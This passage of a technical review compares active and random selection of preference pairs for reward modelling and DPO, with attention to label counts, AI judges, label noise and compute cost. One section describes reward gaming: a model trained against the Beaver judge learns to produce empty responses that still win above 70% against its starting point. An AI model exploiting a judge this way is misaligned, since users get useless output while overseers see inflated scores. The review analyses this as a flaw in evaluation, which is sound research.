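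Zhao and Jun also favour near-ties, but only where the model is still unsure which response is better. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, their algorithm stops after finitely many labels with a reward model that predicts the right winner for every pair in the pool. The main term in the number of labels is proportional to

$$\min_{w}\,\max_{i}\,\frac{d_i^\top H_w^{-1}d_i}{\Delta_i^2},$$

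where $w$ divides the labels among the pairs, $H_w$ is the resulting Fisher information and $\Delta_i$ is the true reward difference for pair $i$. Up to a constant, no algorithm with the same guarantee can improve on this term. The constant is about 1.2 if no response wins more than 88% of the time, but about 19 if some win 99.3% of the time.

The guarantee requires a reward that is linear in known features, people who follow the assumed choice model exactly, and no exact ties. The algorithm may also query the same pair many times, and it treats the answers as independent. It needs far more labels than any real budget allows. With ten features, 1,000 pairs, $\delta=0.05$ and no response winning more than about 89% of the time, the formula for the warm-up phase alone gives about eight million labels. After the main phase, the algorithm collects a new label for every query from that phase,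 because the proof doesn't hold for labels that influenced later queries.

Zhao and Jun therefore also propose a simple greedy rule without this guarantee. It labels the pair with the largest value of

$$D_i-|\hat\Delta_i|,$$

where $D_i$ is half the width of the confidence interval and $\hat\Delta_i$ is the estimated reward difference. This is how far the interval would have to shrink to exclude zero. Suppose 100 pairs each depend on a different feature, and all have a reward difference of 1 except one, which has a difference of 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a rule that looks only at the widths needs about 10,000 labels, and the greedy rule needs about 200. They report that their algorithms also used labels more efficiently than existing methods on real preference datasets. They leave open how much a better reward model improves the language model trained with it.

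### Random choice with the same number of labels

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against active selection. It compared APL with random selection in online DPO, where the language model writes new responses throughout training and a judge labels some of them. Both methods used the same number of labels and training steps. The models were Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and the tasks were harmlessness, helpfulness and following general instructions. The judges were three open reward models (DeBERTa, Skywork and Beaver) and three sizes of GPT-5.

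Each result is the average win rate against the starting model over three runs. Random choice did better in 17 of the 27 comparisons and APL in 10. The GPT-5 judges gave the clearest results, shown here as percentages.

| Task | Model | Judge | Random | APL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5-mini | 85.5 | 78.5 |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1 | 66.4 |
| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | GPT-5-mini | 68.5 | 65.1 |
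| Instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7 | 49.0 |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 58.1 | 51.6 |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-nano | 53.4 | 49.1 |

Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection brings little or no benefit, but with these judges it did worse than random choice every time, by 3.4 to 18.7 points. On general instructions, the models trained on APL's choices were hardly better than the starting model.

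Oh and colleagues also measured accuracy on seven benchmarks to check whether training had damaged the models' general abilities. Average accuracy fell by more than nine points in six of the 27 settings with random choice and in three with APL. They suggest that APL may prevent some of these collapses with fragile models. But the standard deviations in these settings are large, as they would be if only one of the three runs in each had collapsed. In that case, six runs collapsed with random choice and three with APL, out of 81 for each method, and the difference could easily be chance.

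### Whether the result extends to gradient-based selection

Oh and colleagues tested only one selector, APL, and say that others might behave differently. They describe APL as uncertainty-based, but only its first stage, which chooses prompts, fits that description. Its second stage favours pairs with large differences in implicit reward, which are the pairs whose winner the model predicts most confidently. Uncertainty sampling would rank these pairs last because their $p(1-p)$ is small.

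DPO adds another problem. While the policy is still close to the reference model, the difference in implicit reward is approximately

$$\Delta\approx(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})^\top d.$$

A large difference means that training has already moved the parameters in the direction of the pair's contrast. APL's second stage therefore tends to choose pairs that repeat what the model has just learned. To avoid this, ActiveDPO uses $V^{-1}$ and D-optimal selection uses the inverse Fisher information.

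Earlier experiments found the same weakness. In Shen and colleagues' comparison, the rule that picks the largest predicted reward differences performed worse than D-optimal selection. Lin and colleagues found that APL did worse than random choice with Llama-2. They suggest that choosing pairs with large predicted differences helps early on, when some of the confident predictions are wrong, but later yields pairs from which the model learns little.

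The result therefore doesn't directly count against selectors that use gradients and curvature, though Oh and colleagues' explanation would apply there too. They argue that a well-pretrained model needs only slight adjustment and that its own responses are already varied and relevant, so a random sample contains most of what a selector could find. If so, a better score could improve only a little on random choice. Consistent with this, Lin and colleagues observe that selection methods tend to perform more alike on larger models.

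The number of labels may also matter. Oh and colleagues used 10,000 examples per task and compared the methods at the end of training. ActiveDPO chose 50 pairs per round, so its advantage appeared after far fewer labels. Both results could be right if selection speeds up early learning and random choice then catches up. Testing this would require full learning curves for ActiveDPO, D-optimal selection and random choice, with the same models and judges that Oh and colleagues used.

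### AI judges in place of people

Online experiments need a label for every new response they select, and paying people to label them all would be expensive. Shen and colleagues, Lin and colleagues, and Oh and colleagues all used AI judges instead. Belakaria and colleagues, and Han and colleagues in their test with Anthropic's data, used existing human labels, which restricted them to responses written in advance.

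When the same judge labels the pairs and grades the result, a selector can look successful because it trains the model to produce responses that judge scores highly. For example, Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B to be harmless, with Beaver as the judge. The average response shrank from 206 characters to 4 after 300 steps, and by step 500 every sampled response was empty. Empty responses are harmless but useless, yet the win rate over the starting model rose above 70%.

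For ActiveDPO's long-answer task, Lin and colleagues used the same DeBERTa reward model that Oh and colleagues chose as their weak judge. On harmlessness, some models had win rates above 90% under that judge while their benchmark accuracy fell. Those collapses came from a different task and longer training, so they don't show that ActiveDPO's models were damaged, but they do mean that a higher average reward from this judge isn't enough evidence of better answers. Lin and colleagues report no benchmark scores that would show whether ActiveDPO's models improved.

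A biased judge can also affect active and random selection differently, as *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) shows. Let $p_{\text{judge}}$ and $p_{\text{human}}$ be the probabilities that the judge and people prefer the first response. Averaged over the selected pairs, the judge's errors pull the reward model away from the human target in the direction

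$$\mathbb E\big[(p_{\text{judge}}-p_{\text{human}})\,d\big].$$

Suppose an AI judge overvalues length in answers to factual questions and undervalues it by the same amount in casual conversation. In a random sample with equal numbers of both, the errors can cancel. If a selector scores the factual questions as more informative and mostly chooses those, the reward model learns to prefer long answers. Random choice would then do better than the selector, but for a reason that disappears with human annotators. The judge's bias could also make the selector look better than random choice, if the selector happens to avoid the pairs on which the judge is biased.

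### Changing pools, noisy labels and compute

In online training, each selector changes the pool from which it later chooses. After one round, a model trained on ActiveDPO's pairs and one trained on random pairs write different responses. If ActiveDPO then does better, the reason may be that its pool has improved, not that it chooses better from a given pool. This matters for judging a score, though not for someone who only wants a good final model. It also made the comparison with APO unequal, because Lin and colleagues implemented APO as originally published, without regenerating the responses, so APO kept choosing among outdated ones.

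Shen and colleagues avoided this by preparing ten responses to every prompt in advance, so all the rules had the same kind of pool. This makes their experiment a cleaner test of selection, but it gives less evidence about training a policy whose responses keep changing.

Label noise changes which pairs are worth labelling. The Bradley–Terry model allows for inconsistent answers to close calls, but not for careless errors. If annotators record the wrong choice in 10% of cases, regardless of the pair, the information from a label falls by 36% when $p=0.5$ and by 61% when $p=0.9$. One-sided pairs lose more because a surprising label is more likely to be a mistake. In the example of pairs A and B, the one-sided pair, B, had the higher squared influence, 0.09 compared with 0.0625 for A. With 10% errors, the scores fall to about 0.035 for B and 0.04 for A, so A ranks first. An experiment would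 not show this effect if its labels came from an AI judge that always prefers the response with the higher score, because the judge's answers to close calls are perfectly consistent.

In Oh and colleagues' figures, one cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with APL and 9 with random choice. At 4 dollars an hour for a GPU, the extra 172 seconds cost about 19 cents, or 0.3 cents per label if each cycle labels 64 pairs, the size of the training batch. That is negligible for human comparisons, which cost between 10 cents and 5 dollars each, but it adds a lot to the cost of a free or very cheap AI judgement.

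ActiveDPO takes more compute because it needs gradients, and it scores 60 pairs for each one it labels. At the speed and GPU price used earlier for Min and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model, this adds about 1.3 cents per label, plus the cost of generating 60 responses. If a label costs 10 cents, selection would have to reduce the number of labels by about 12% to cover the cost of the gradients alone. With AI judges, the same money might be better spent on labelling more random pairs, and an experiment that compares methods at the same number of labels can't show which use of the money is better.
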